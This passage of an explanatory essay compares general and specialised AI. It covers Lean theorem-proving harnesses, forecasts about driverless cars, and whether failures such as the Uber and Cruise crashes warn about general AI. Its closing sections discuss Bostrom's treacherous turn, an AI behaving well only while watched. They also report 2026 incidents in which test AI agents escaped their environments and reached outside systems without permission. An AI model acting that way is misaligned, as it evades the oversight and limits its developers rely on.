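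The model starts with a file that contains the theorem and a gap where the proof should go. It reasons, edits the file, and immediately sees Lean's errors and any remaining goals. It can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof. When it submits the file or reaches its turn limit, a separate program checks that the proof is complete and that the theorem hasn't changed. If the check fails, a language model summarises what has been proved, what went wrong and which theorems might help. The model then continues from the same file with the summary, until it succeeds or the budget runs out. One successful attempt took 95 hours of active work.

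With a single run per problem, h1 got these results:

| Test | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench: problems from an undergraduate contest | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 |
| IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 |
| FATE-X: algebra at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 |
| FC100-solved: research conjectures that people have already settled | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 |
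| FormalQualBench: theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 23 |

Extra attempts also solved the last two PutnamBench problems, at an average cost of about $18 per problem across the whole set. Aleph Prover, a specialised system, had already solved all 672 problems for about $74 each. The IMO problems cost about $8 each.

h1 also did well against provers that developers had trained for Lean. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight general model, it matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions on FC100-solved while spending less than an estimated $0.30 on any problem. It solved 43 problems on FATE-X, against 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model trained to write Lean.

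The comparison with AlphaProof is striking but not very fair. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a newer model, and it may have trained on some of the already published solutions to the FC100 problems. Moalla and colleagues can't measure this exposure. It is less of a concern for the 2026 IMO, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the problems did.

In the better-controlled comparisons, h1 and a more elaborate harness use the same general model, so any difference comes from the harness. Moalla and colleagues also compare costs in dollars, because an "attempt" means different things in different systems. A single attempt by Goedel-Architect, for example, can include 16 revisions of its plan. Goedel-Architect draws up a diagram of smaller theorems and assigns separate agents to prove them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses language models to rate proof sketches while several provers, including AlphaProof,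 work on them in parallel. MerLean also prescribes how its agents should work.

| Test | Model in both harnesses | Elaborate harness | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
| Five open problems posed by Paul Erdős | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% success, $317 per success | 82.5% success, $121 per success |
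| FormalQualBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118 each | 9 solved, $44 each |

Goedel-Architect needed up to four runs, with prose proofs as hints, to solve 597 problems, while h1 used one run and no hints. In h1, GPT-5.2 solved the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam contest for $82, whereas another group had switched to a special workflow with a $1,000 budget for that problem.

These comparisons support the bitter lesson, but they provide less evidence about specialist models than the paper's subtitle, *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving*, might suggest. In all three rows, both harnesses rely on a general model. The human-designed procedure around the model is mostly what lost its advantage. h1 is itself a narrow system, built only to write proofs in Lean.

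### What specialised parts still add

h1's simplicity is partly misleading, because its tools for working with Lean matter a great deal. Without the search tools, the means of testing fragments and the display of goals and definitions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 of 100 PutnamBench problems. With them, it solved 69. In AxProverBase, another simple loop that makes the model rewrite the whole proof each time, the same model solved only 18. More than 40% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at a badly written line for importing part of the library, an error that h1 rules out by importing all of Mathlib in advance.

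Even a very capable general agent gained from these tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 63 FATE-X problems with Claude Opus 4.8, and 73 when Moalla and colleagues gave it h1's prompt and Lean tools. The same model solved 83 in h1 itself. Much of this last gain probably came from h1 starting another round after every rejection, whereas Claude Code can stop without finding a proof or without checking the one it has.

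The more elaborate harnesses also still have some use. AlphaProof Nexus solved a sixth Erdős problem on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended with Lean running out of time. MerLean kept its one-problem lead over h1 on FormalQualBench even after repeated attempts. h1 overtook it with the next version of the model, Claude Opus 4.8, but MerLean would probably have improved with that version too. However, Moalla and colleagues compared the approaches on 707 benchmark problems and found only two that a specialised harness solved and h1 didn't.

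Specialist and general models can also help each other. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) paired a small prover trained on Lean with GPT-5-mini. The prover wrote more precise tactics, while GPT-5-mini made better use of definitions from elsewhere in a project. The share of theorems the pair proved was 12.8 percentage points higher than the average of the two models working alone, with 22% fewer model calls. Switching between the two on a fixed schedule also worked better than letting GPT-5-mini choose what to do next, which is the opposite of h1's finding. This is probably because both models were small and dated, and weak models may need a prescribed procedure that stronger ones can do without.

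Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, found a larger gain with a stronger general agent. They trained an open-weight model and evolved a harness for it to translate prose theorems and proofs into Lean without changing the theorem's meaning. Within four attempts, Claude Code did this correctly for 41.9% of their test problems and the specialist for 36.7%. Claude Code with the specialist's help reached 79.8%.

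Most of that gain may not require a specially trained model. Claude Code reached 72.5% when it instead used Numina-Lean-Agent, a set of Lean tools and instructions. The trained specialist added somewhat more, but the test came from the same kinds of source as its training data, which may have favoured the specialist.

### Why exact checking favoured general models

In driving, a specialised network is useful because it is fast and predictable within its limits. These qualities matter much less in Lean, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one proof.

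Lean's feedback also lets a model do better than it would by repeatedly starting over. An error message shows where a proof breaks, so the model can keep the parts that work. On the five Erdős problems, h1 reached its 82.5% success rate at an average cost of $138, including failures, when it kept working on one attempt. It needed $202 to do at least as well with up to three separate attempts.

When a checker rejects mistaken proofs, having many ideas matters more than being reliable. This favours general models trained on most of mathematics. Lean proofs are also programs, so general models benefit from the enormous effort developers have put into teaching them to write and repair code. A specialist prover learns from the same checker but starts with less of this knowledge.

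Because proofs can be checked exactly, theorem proving suited specialised systems, as chess did. It suited general models even more once they were good enough to use the feedback from those checks.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as arguing that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If so, we should expect similar progress sooner in programming and chip design than in driving or housework. Even millions of simulated tests can't establish that a driving system will be safe on a real road with the certainty that Lean provides for a proof.

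### Was it a by-product of generality?

Some of the progress clearly came from general improvements, since h1 stayed the same while the models inside it got better. On FC100-solved, h1 needed a budget of $25 per problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro to match the 66 solutions of an earlier Google DeepMind agent, but less than $9 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Using tools, writing long programs and keeping track of days of work are useful for much more than mathematics.

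But developers train general reasoning models heavily on mathematics, partly because its answers are easy to check and partly because mathematical results are good publicity. These models therefore have some of a specialist's advantages. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of mathematical training from that of general training, for example by training one model on mathematics alone and another on everything, with the same amount of computation.

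The results are strong evidence against the view that only general AI could master theorem proving. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six IMO problems in h1 but couldn't get a Corolla past the first corner of a course marked with cones. The models that settled research problems also got very good at proofs while they were still far from being able to do almost everything a person can.

The mixed answer fits best, though the specialised part is much smaller than in driving or robotics. Waymo needed its own sensors, maps and millions of miles of recordings before Gemini could add anything. In theorem proving, the general model does nearly all the proving, and the specialised part consists mainly of Lean, its library, a few tools and extra mathematical training. Even this part may not need human designers for long, since Moalla and colleagues expect that models could eventually build their own harnesses.

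Theorem proving is solved for contest problems, but not for mathematics as a whole. h1 tried 236 problems from a collection of open conjectures and settled eight. Jana and colleagues report that no model had proved more than 20% of the theorems in ArXivLean, a small set drawn from recent research papers. h1 also works on a single file, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

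## Who expected which order, and how have their forecasts fared?

Forecasters who expected machines to master theorem proving before physical work got the order right. Nearly every company that gave a date for driverless cars was too optimistic, while a well-known sceptic was probably too pessimistic about driverless taxis. Forecasters disagree about whether slow progress on cars shows that general AI is far away.

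### Chess, proofs and hands

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave an early version of the view that only general AI would solve narrow tasks. He predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, judges that the chess computer Deep Blue thoroughly disproved this. It couldn't answer even simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one.

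After Kasparov beat the first Deep Blue in 1996, Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. A year later an improved Deep Blue won the rematch, though it was no better at discussing poetry. Stepping back may be essential to intelligence, but a machine became the best at chess without it.

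The roboticist Hans Moravec did better. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks. People find the skills at the peaks easy because evolution has long selected for them, whereas proving theorems did little for our ancestors' survival. He thought the water had just reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

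Moravec was right that chess and theorem proving would come before skilled hands, but less accurate about how hard some skills would be for machines. He put proofs next to chess, which was reasonable because a program had proved a conjecture in 1996 that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. Yet machines took almost three more decades to master even contest problems. He rated social interaction as hard as hand-eye coordination, but chatbots could hold a fluent conversation years before a robot could tidy an unfamiliar living room.

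His hardware forecast has held up well. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina, and 100 trillion to match the brain, which is about 100,000 times as large. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. The computer in Waymo's cars already performs ten times as many operations a second, though these are simpler than the instructions he had in mind. If his estimate is roughly right, a lack of computing power isn't the main reason that cars still can't drive everywhere.

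### Driving as a lower bound on general AI

In May 2019, Brooks used driving to argue in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that general AI was a long way off. General AI could drive a car, since people can, but driving doesn't require general AI, so driverless cars should arrive first or at the same time. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was predicting that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years. If so, general AI would arrive no earlier than about 2049. Brooks thought even this was much too soon. He had answered 2200 in a survey of 18 researchers, whose average answer was 2099, and later wished he had said 2300.

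Urmson's words don't support the argument very well. In an April 2019 interview with The Verge, *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, he expected small deployments within five years, after which the cars would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". That June he told Slate they would be in a handful of cities in five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* When a reader quoted similar remarks, Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. But Urmson was describing how long the cars would take to spread, and he discussed Levels 4 and 5 together. Replacing most of the world's cars would take decades even if a perfect driving system went on sale tomorrow.

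Brooks later warned against this kind of mistake in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), writing that people make badly wrong predictions because they jump between the time scales of research and deployment.

The argument would have a gap even if Urmson had meant Level 5. Suppose general AI arrived in 2035. It could drive cars, or build a system that did, so a forecast of Level 5 in 2049 would be wrong. Engineers who extrapolate from past progress in driving usually ignore this possibility. We can't use such a forecast to show that general AI won't arrive by 2035, because the forecast is based on that assumption.

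Brooks also needs general AI to include driving, which definitions limited to non-physical work leave out.

### Why general AI might come first

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2023 that general AI might well arrive before robotaxis. He defined general AI as a program that could replace any remote worker and do every important remote task better than the best human. He would count robotaxis as having arrived when they provided a million fairly normal rides a day without anyone watching and ready to take over.

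His first reason was computing power. A network small enough for a car was about the size of an ant's brain. A developer can make a chatbot's network a hundred times larger by buying more processors, but he estimated that making a Tesla's network even ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the car's price and cut its range by 6%.

His second reason was that a car that makes a mistake may kill someone, while a chatbot can apologise for a badly worded message. Kokotajlo thought that if cars and people bounced off each other, as in a video game, robotaxis would probably exist already. He also expected AI to automate AI research before either goal was reached. Companies would then have to choose what to build with the automated research, and he thought they would probably choose general AI.

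He gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, but became less sure that it would come first after a reader showed him data from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise's total mileage was growing about tenfold a year, and another reader extrapolated that it would approach a trillion miles by the end of 2027. Cruise suspended its service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, as Brooks recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026).

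Neither side has been proved right yet. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September. California accounts for more than half of Waymo's driverless miles, so the company's total is probably around a tenth of Kokotajlo's million rides a day. General AI by his definition hasn't arrived either.

Progress since then has depended partly on how much harm mistakes do. A system can fail at a proof any number of times without harm, and general models mastered contest problems quickly. But mistakes in folding laundry also do little harm, and the robots that do it are still less reliable than driverless taxis. For robots, the shortage of data seems to matter more.

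Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving research from 2017 to 2022, took a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 and thought the product was close. He now describes the slow progress toward reliability as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

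A rough calculation shows how long it can take to turn a demonstration into a product. Suppose a car would have an injury crash every ten miles if nobody intervened. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have one about every 265,000 miles, so the car needs to improve by a factor of 26,500, or about four and a half nines, to match them. At Karpathy's pace, that would take seven to eleven years. A car that started in 2014 would have matched human drivers between 2021 and 2025, which is close to what Waymo achieved.

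Karpathy's rule is more optimistic than the earlier calculation, in which a learner that only memorises could need a hundred times as much data for each tenfold improvement. The work for each extra nine of reliability can stay constant only if data become easier to collect or methods improve.

Karpathy also weakens Kokotajlo's contrast between cars and office work by pointing out that mistakes in production software can do serious harm too, such as exposing millions of people's personal data. General AI that replaced the engineers responsible for such software would have its own march of nines. That march should be faster where a computer can check the work, as Lean does for proofs.

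### Does driving need human-level AI?

Juergen Reers of the consultancy Accenture said in a panel interview by Ziegler (2023), *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving?*, that driving without limits (Level 5) would need human-level AI, and that nobody had an accepted theory of how to build such AI. If he is right, nobody will achieve Level 5 before general AI.

Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that treating driving purely as an AI problem was a "red herring". Aircraft, trains and nuclear power plants have some autonomy without AI. A camera's neural network may not recognise a kangaroo or a person in a strange costume, but radar or lidar will detect that something is there, and the car can slow down. Even so, he thought Level 5 might never be possible. He disagreed with Reers mostly about how to build more limited services.

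Waymo's record supports Rajkumar on those limited services, but its cars' failures at roadworks show where extra sensors stop helping. A car can detect every cone and still drive into a closed lane if it doesn't understand what a row of cones means.

In reply to kraemahz, one reader argued that a car only has to make decisions of the sort people make in a few seconds, so it doesn't need many of the abilities that general AI does. But another pointed out that criminals could stop a driverless car with dummies or cardboard silhouettes, whereas a human driver might recognise the trap and keep going. To resist every such trick, a car might have to understand people about as well as other people do.

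But a car doesn't have to handle every strange situation to be safer than a human. Waymo's cars could have three more injury crashes per million miles because of situations they can't handle and still have fewer than human drivers. So the claim that driving is AI-complete is plausible if the car has to cope with everything a competent person could, but not if it only has to be safer than people on most roads.

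Yann LeCun thinks driving and human-level AI both depend on building a machine that learns how the world works. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with driving systems that need millions or billions of labelled examples and still drive less reliably than people. LeCun (2026) repeated the comparison in his April lecture slides, asking why AI could prove theorems when he still had no Level 5 car or domestic robot. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, his answer is that AI needs "world models", which learn about the physical world as a child or an animal does.

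The 20 hours don't include what the teenager already knows, which is partly LeCun's point. Even so, seventeen years of waking life come to only about 100,000 hours, and Tesla's customers together drive that many hours in about half an hour. People clearly learn from far less data, but a company can make up for inefficient learning with enough data. LeCun's 2022 claim that machines drive less reliably than people no longer holds on the streets where Waymo operates.

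LeCun also treats the lack of a Level 5 car as evidence that language models don't understand the physical world. But most driving systems learn mainly from driving, so their limits are weak evidence about language models. The tests in which general models got lost in a simulated Hong Kong or misjudged a lane of cones support his view much better.

### When is a late car evidence about general AI?

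In *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, Bouchard (2023) makes the inference from cars to general AI testable by asking how likely it is that nobody would have built a Level 5 car by 2023 if general AI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance of general AI by 2035, and thinks that if it won't arrive by then, there was a 90% chance that Level 5 cars would still not exist in 2023. If they think that chance was only 20% in a world where general AI does arrive by 2035, the absence of Level 5 cars in 2023 should lower their 50% to 18%. If they think it was 80%, their forecast should fall only to 47%. The absence of these cars is weak evidence against general AI by 2035 if they would probably be late either way.

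Bouchard lists six reasons why they might be late either way:

| Possible reason | Bouchard's view in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Driving needs something close to general AI | Highly plausible |
| AI improves so fast that general AI follows soon after Level 5 | Moderately plausible |
| Driving lacks data on the scale of the internet | Fairly implausible, because Tesla has so much |
| Robotics is too hard, or unimportant, for an otherwise general AI | Highly implausible |
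| A car can't carry a large enough computer | The most plausible objection |
| A car can't learn by trial and error | Somewhat plausible |

Bouchard called the fourth reason special pleading, but it looks much stronger now that general models have become far better at proofs than at steering a car or a robot. Physical skill evidently doesn't improve as fast as reasoning.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replied to Bouchard that twelve years is a long time in this field. Twelve years earlier, in 2011, researchers considered a network with ten layers and 60 million parameters enormous. Byrnes argued that nobody should confidently rule out general AI by 2035, though he wasn't confidently predicting it.

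A delay in a narrow domain is evidence about general AI only when the same obstacle affects both. Slow permits, expensive sensors and small onboard computers delay self-driving cars but not a model that does office work from a data centre. Trouble with unfamiliar situations could delay both. Waymo's repeated mistakes with school buses and roadworks are therefore better evidence that general AI is hard than its small fleet is.

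### How the dated forecasts did

Driving has the longest record of forecasts with dates. Urmson's from 2015 comes from Claims Journal (2015), and Brooks and his readers collected most of the others:

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015: members of the public will use test cars on public roads in two to five years | Right. Waymo had 400 approved riders in Phoenix by 2019, with safety drivers |
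| Elon Musk, 2015: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2017: people will be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas will need no human attention in 2020 | Wrong |
| Brooks, 2019: there will be no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 | Right |
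| Urmson, 2019: driverless cars will be in a handful of cities in five to ten years | Right. Waymo was in 14 by September 2026 |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands will be on the road within five years | Wrong. Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026 |

Other companies did no better than Musk. Brooks tracks twenty forecasts that executives made around 2017, and says that none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true. He chose and scored them himself, but people in the industry have admitted the same mistake. Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, acknowledged in 2019 that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?*

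These failures are stronger evidence against the forecast dates than against the order. Driverless taxis arrived years late but still before general AI, as the specialist-first answer predicts for driving within limits.

At the start of 2018, Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". He didn't count his forecast as wrong, because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't stop everywhere a human driver would.

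In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks relaxed his rule about remote help when judging another forecast, that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He declared that forecast safe because Waymo would have to go from ten cities in 2026 to fifty in 2027. Waymo had passed ten by September, but would still have to more than triple its cities in 2027 to reach fifty. Under the relaxed rule, his 2032 forecast looks wrong unless current services fail its condition on stopping places.

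His forecasts for robots have held up better. He expects robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not be on sale before 2030, or affordable before 2035. In July he wrote that nobody had shown one even in a laboratory. Three months later Figure tested a robot in unfamiliar homes, a step towards the kind he described, but it was still far from reliable.

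Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would be able to do any remote job by 2027. If that happens and Brooks is right about hands, cognitive work will be automated at least nine years before robots can match human dexterity. But Brooks himself expects general AI to arrive centuries after driverless cars.

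## Would failures of narrow systems warn us about general AI?

Driverless car crashes have led regulators to act within weeks, and have taught people a lot about careless testing and poor disclosure. These crashes are weak evidence about how a general AI with unwanted goals would behave. Failures of AI agents in 2026 were more relevant to that danger, but regulators have responded to them more slowly.

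### What makes a failure a warning shot

Early writers on AI safety mostly expected no warning shots. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people could still correct it, and acts on its real aims only when nobody can stop it. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for general AI. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave a building, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no event to make it acceptable in the same way to act on the risk from AI.

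This view assumed that an AI would go from harmless to unstoppable without making clumsy attempts at harm in between. But models have improved very unevenly, and one that proves hard theorems may still misjudge a lane marked by cones. An AI like this might try something harmful long before it could do it well, and people might catch the attempt. Deception is a harder case because people wouldn't notice a successful attempt.

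A failure has to meet five conditions to work as a warning:

- It is limited enough that people can still respond.
- The people who could respond can see it.
- They attribute it to the right cause.
- That cause is relevant to the larger danger.
- They act on it.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, splits some of these further and argues that an event should be visceral, sudden and unexpected to get people's attention. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were more sophisticated, but they cut power for only hours, and few people outside the security field remember them.

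The essay also requires a backlash against AI development, because its authors want an immediate halt to making general AI more capable. Someone who only wanted better testing could count a milder response as a success.

Relevance is the hardest condition to check. Gwern, a writer on AI, argues that people infer that an event is a warning shot rather than observe it. Because nothing terrible happened, anyone who isn't already worried can describe the event as a minor bug with an easy patch. Records can show what a machine did and who saw it, but judging whether the failure points to something worse requires a theory about what future machines will be like.

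### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's own data:

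| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
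| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

When the system detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. The engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also limited how hard the system could brake, and hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. After the delay, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

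Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly.

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, which let it test more cars. It recorded video of its operators but rarely checked the footage. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

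NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber stopped testing the next day and gave the investigators detailed sensor data and video. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the company regretted the death and promised to "further prioritize safety". Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber resumed in Pittsburgh that December, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two people in each car, Volvo's braking switched on and the one-second delay removed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in 2020.

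Other companies and the law changed less. Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests for a while. NTSB asked the federal regulator, NHTSA, to require companies that test on public roads to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary. It repeated the request in a letter that December, and NTSB (2019) lists the safety issues behind it. NTSB also wanted Arizona to have experts review each company's plans before granting a permit. Twenty months after the crash, Arizona had still not set up such a review.

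The Uber crash met most of the conditions for a warning about road tests. It was limited and highly visible, and the car's data let investigators explain it in detail, though it was easy to blame only the person in the car, and prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The crash was a weak warning about general AI. Software that loses track of where a pedestrian was a moment ago has a serious fault, but engineers can find it in a log and fix it, and it has nothing to do with a machine pursuing its own aims. Uber's decisions are more relevant, because the company removed one safeguard after another for ordinary business and engineering reasons, and a company in a hurry to release a general model could do the same.

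### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The Cruise car was travelling at about 19 miles an hour and began to brake only a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. In a blog post about the findings, Cruise went further and wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her".

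The car's next actions were clearly a failure of the system. It stopped briefly, but its software relied on lidar sensors that detected only the woman's raised leg, and it wrongly recorded a collision from the side. The programmed response to a side collision was to pull over out of traffic, while a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong. It drove forward for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, until a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a stop. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without checking.

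By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the car had dragged her. Staff then met NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the San Francisco mayor's office. They planned to play the full video and answer questions, but poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video that afternoon and asked about it. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

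The DMV found out about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere and recalled all 950 of its driving systems, since any of them could make the same mistake.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, sent to NHTSA, left out the dragging. Cruise would pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise met their conditions, including annual reports on its safety compliance. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete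 reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

Losing its permit probably hurt Cruise far more than $2 million in fines. Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff within three months, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo kept its permit and expanded. The crash's effect on the law is harder to trace, though California legislators passed a bill in 2024 that lets police issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules.

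The crash also shows how easily people can misread a warning. The first news stories left out the human driver and blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident. Cruise's leaders became so intent on correcting this that they neglected to explain what their car had done wrong. When Quinn Emanuel's report came out, the programmer Dan Luu read five news stories about it and thought that four were probably written by people who hadn't read it.

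This failure was a little closer than Uber's to what people fear from general AI. The car followed a sensible instruction, to get out of traffic, when doing so caused terrible harm. But it wasn't hiding an aim or resisting correction, and Cruise said a software update would have kept it still.

### If specialised systems come first

If specialised systems solve driving and housework long before general AI arrives, people will have years of accidents to study. Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and roadworks are early examples. Regulators would gain practice investigating machines, and the public would get used to demanding explanations.

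Most of these accidents would be poor evidence about whether general AI will be dangerous, because software is about equally likely to misread a construction zone either way. Delays in developing driverless cars are poor evidence about general AI for the same reason.

A good safety record in narrow systems is equally weak evidence about general AI, but people may find it reassuring. In a scenario Bostrom imagined in 2014, a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Developers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion is correct for every system they have seen, but it fails for an AI that behaves well because it understands that people are watching. Waymo's safety record is good evidence that smarter driving systems have fewer accidents,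 but it is no evidence that a general AI would behave well when nobody is watching.

People can also get used to alarming machines that arrive gradually. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes how Ukraine's forces captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, and how the country's defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of the year. News outlets mostly covered robot assaults as defence-industry stories. According to the essay, people would probably react more strongly if armed robots confronted a crowd in a wealthy democracy. Even then, they might blame the police or the robot's manufacturer rather than the AI developers whose work made the robot possible.

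### If general models come first

If general models master most office work before robots and cars can work everywhere, the early warnings will come mainly from software. Such warnings came in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and reached outside systems without permission.

These incidents are more relevant to the larger danger than a car crash is. The agents went beyond the limits people had set for them, which is what safety researchers fear from a more capable AI. The incidents were also small enough for people to respond to. But Gwern's objection applies here too, since a developer could call an escape a fault in the test environment and fix the fault without asking why the agent exploited it.

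The incidents led to the first enforcement test of the European Union's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office had received enforcement powers in August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

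Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law applies, and some argue that a research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the law doesn't cover the tests in which developers are most likely to discover dangerous behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies by 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

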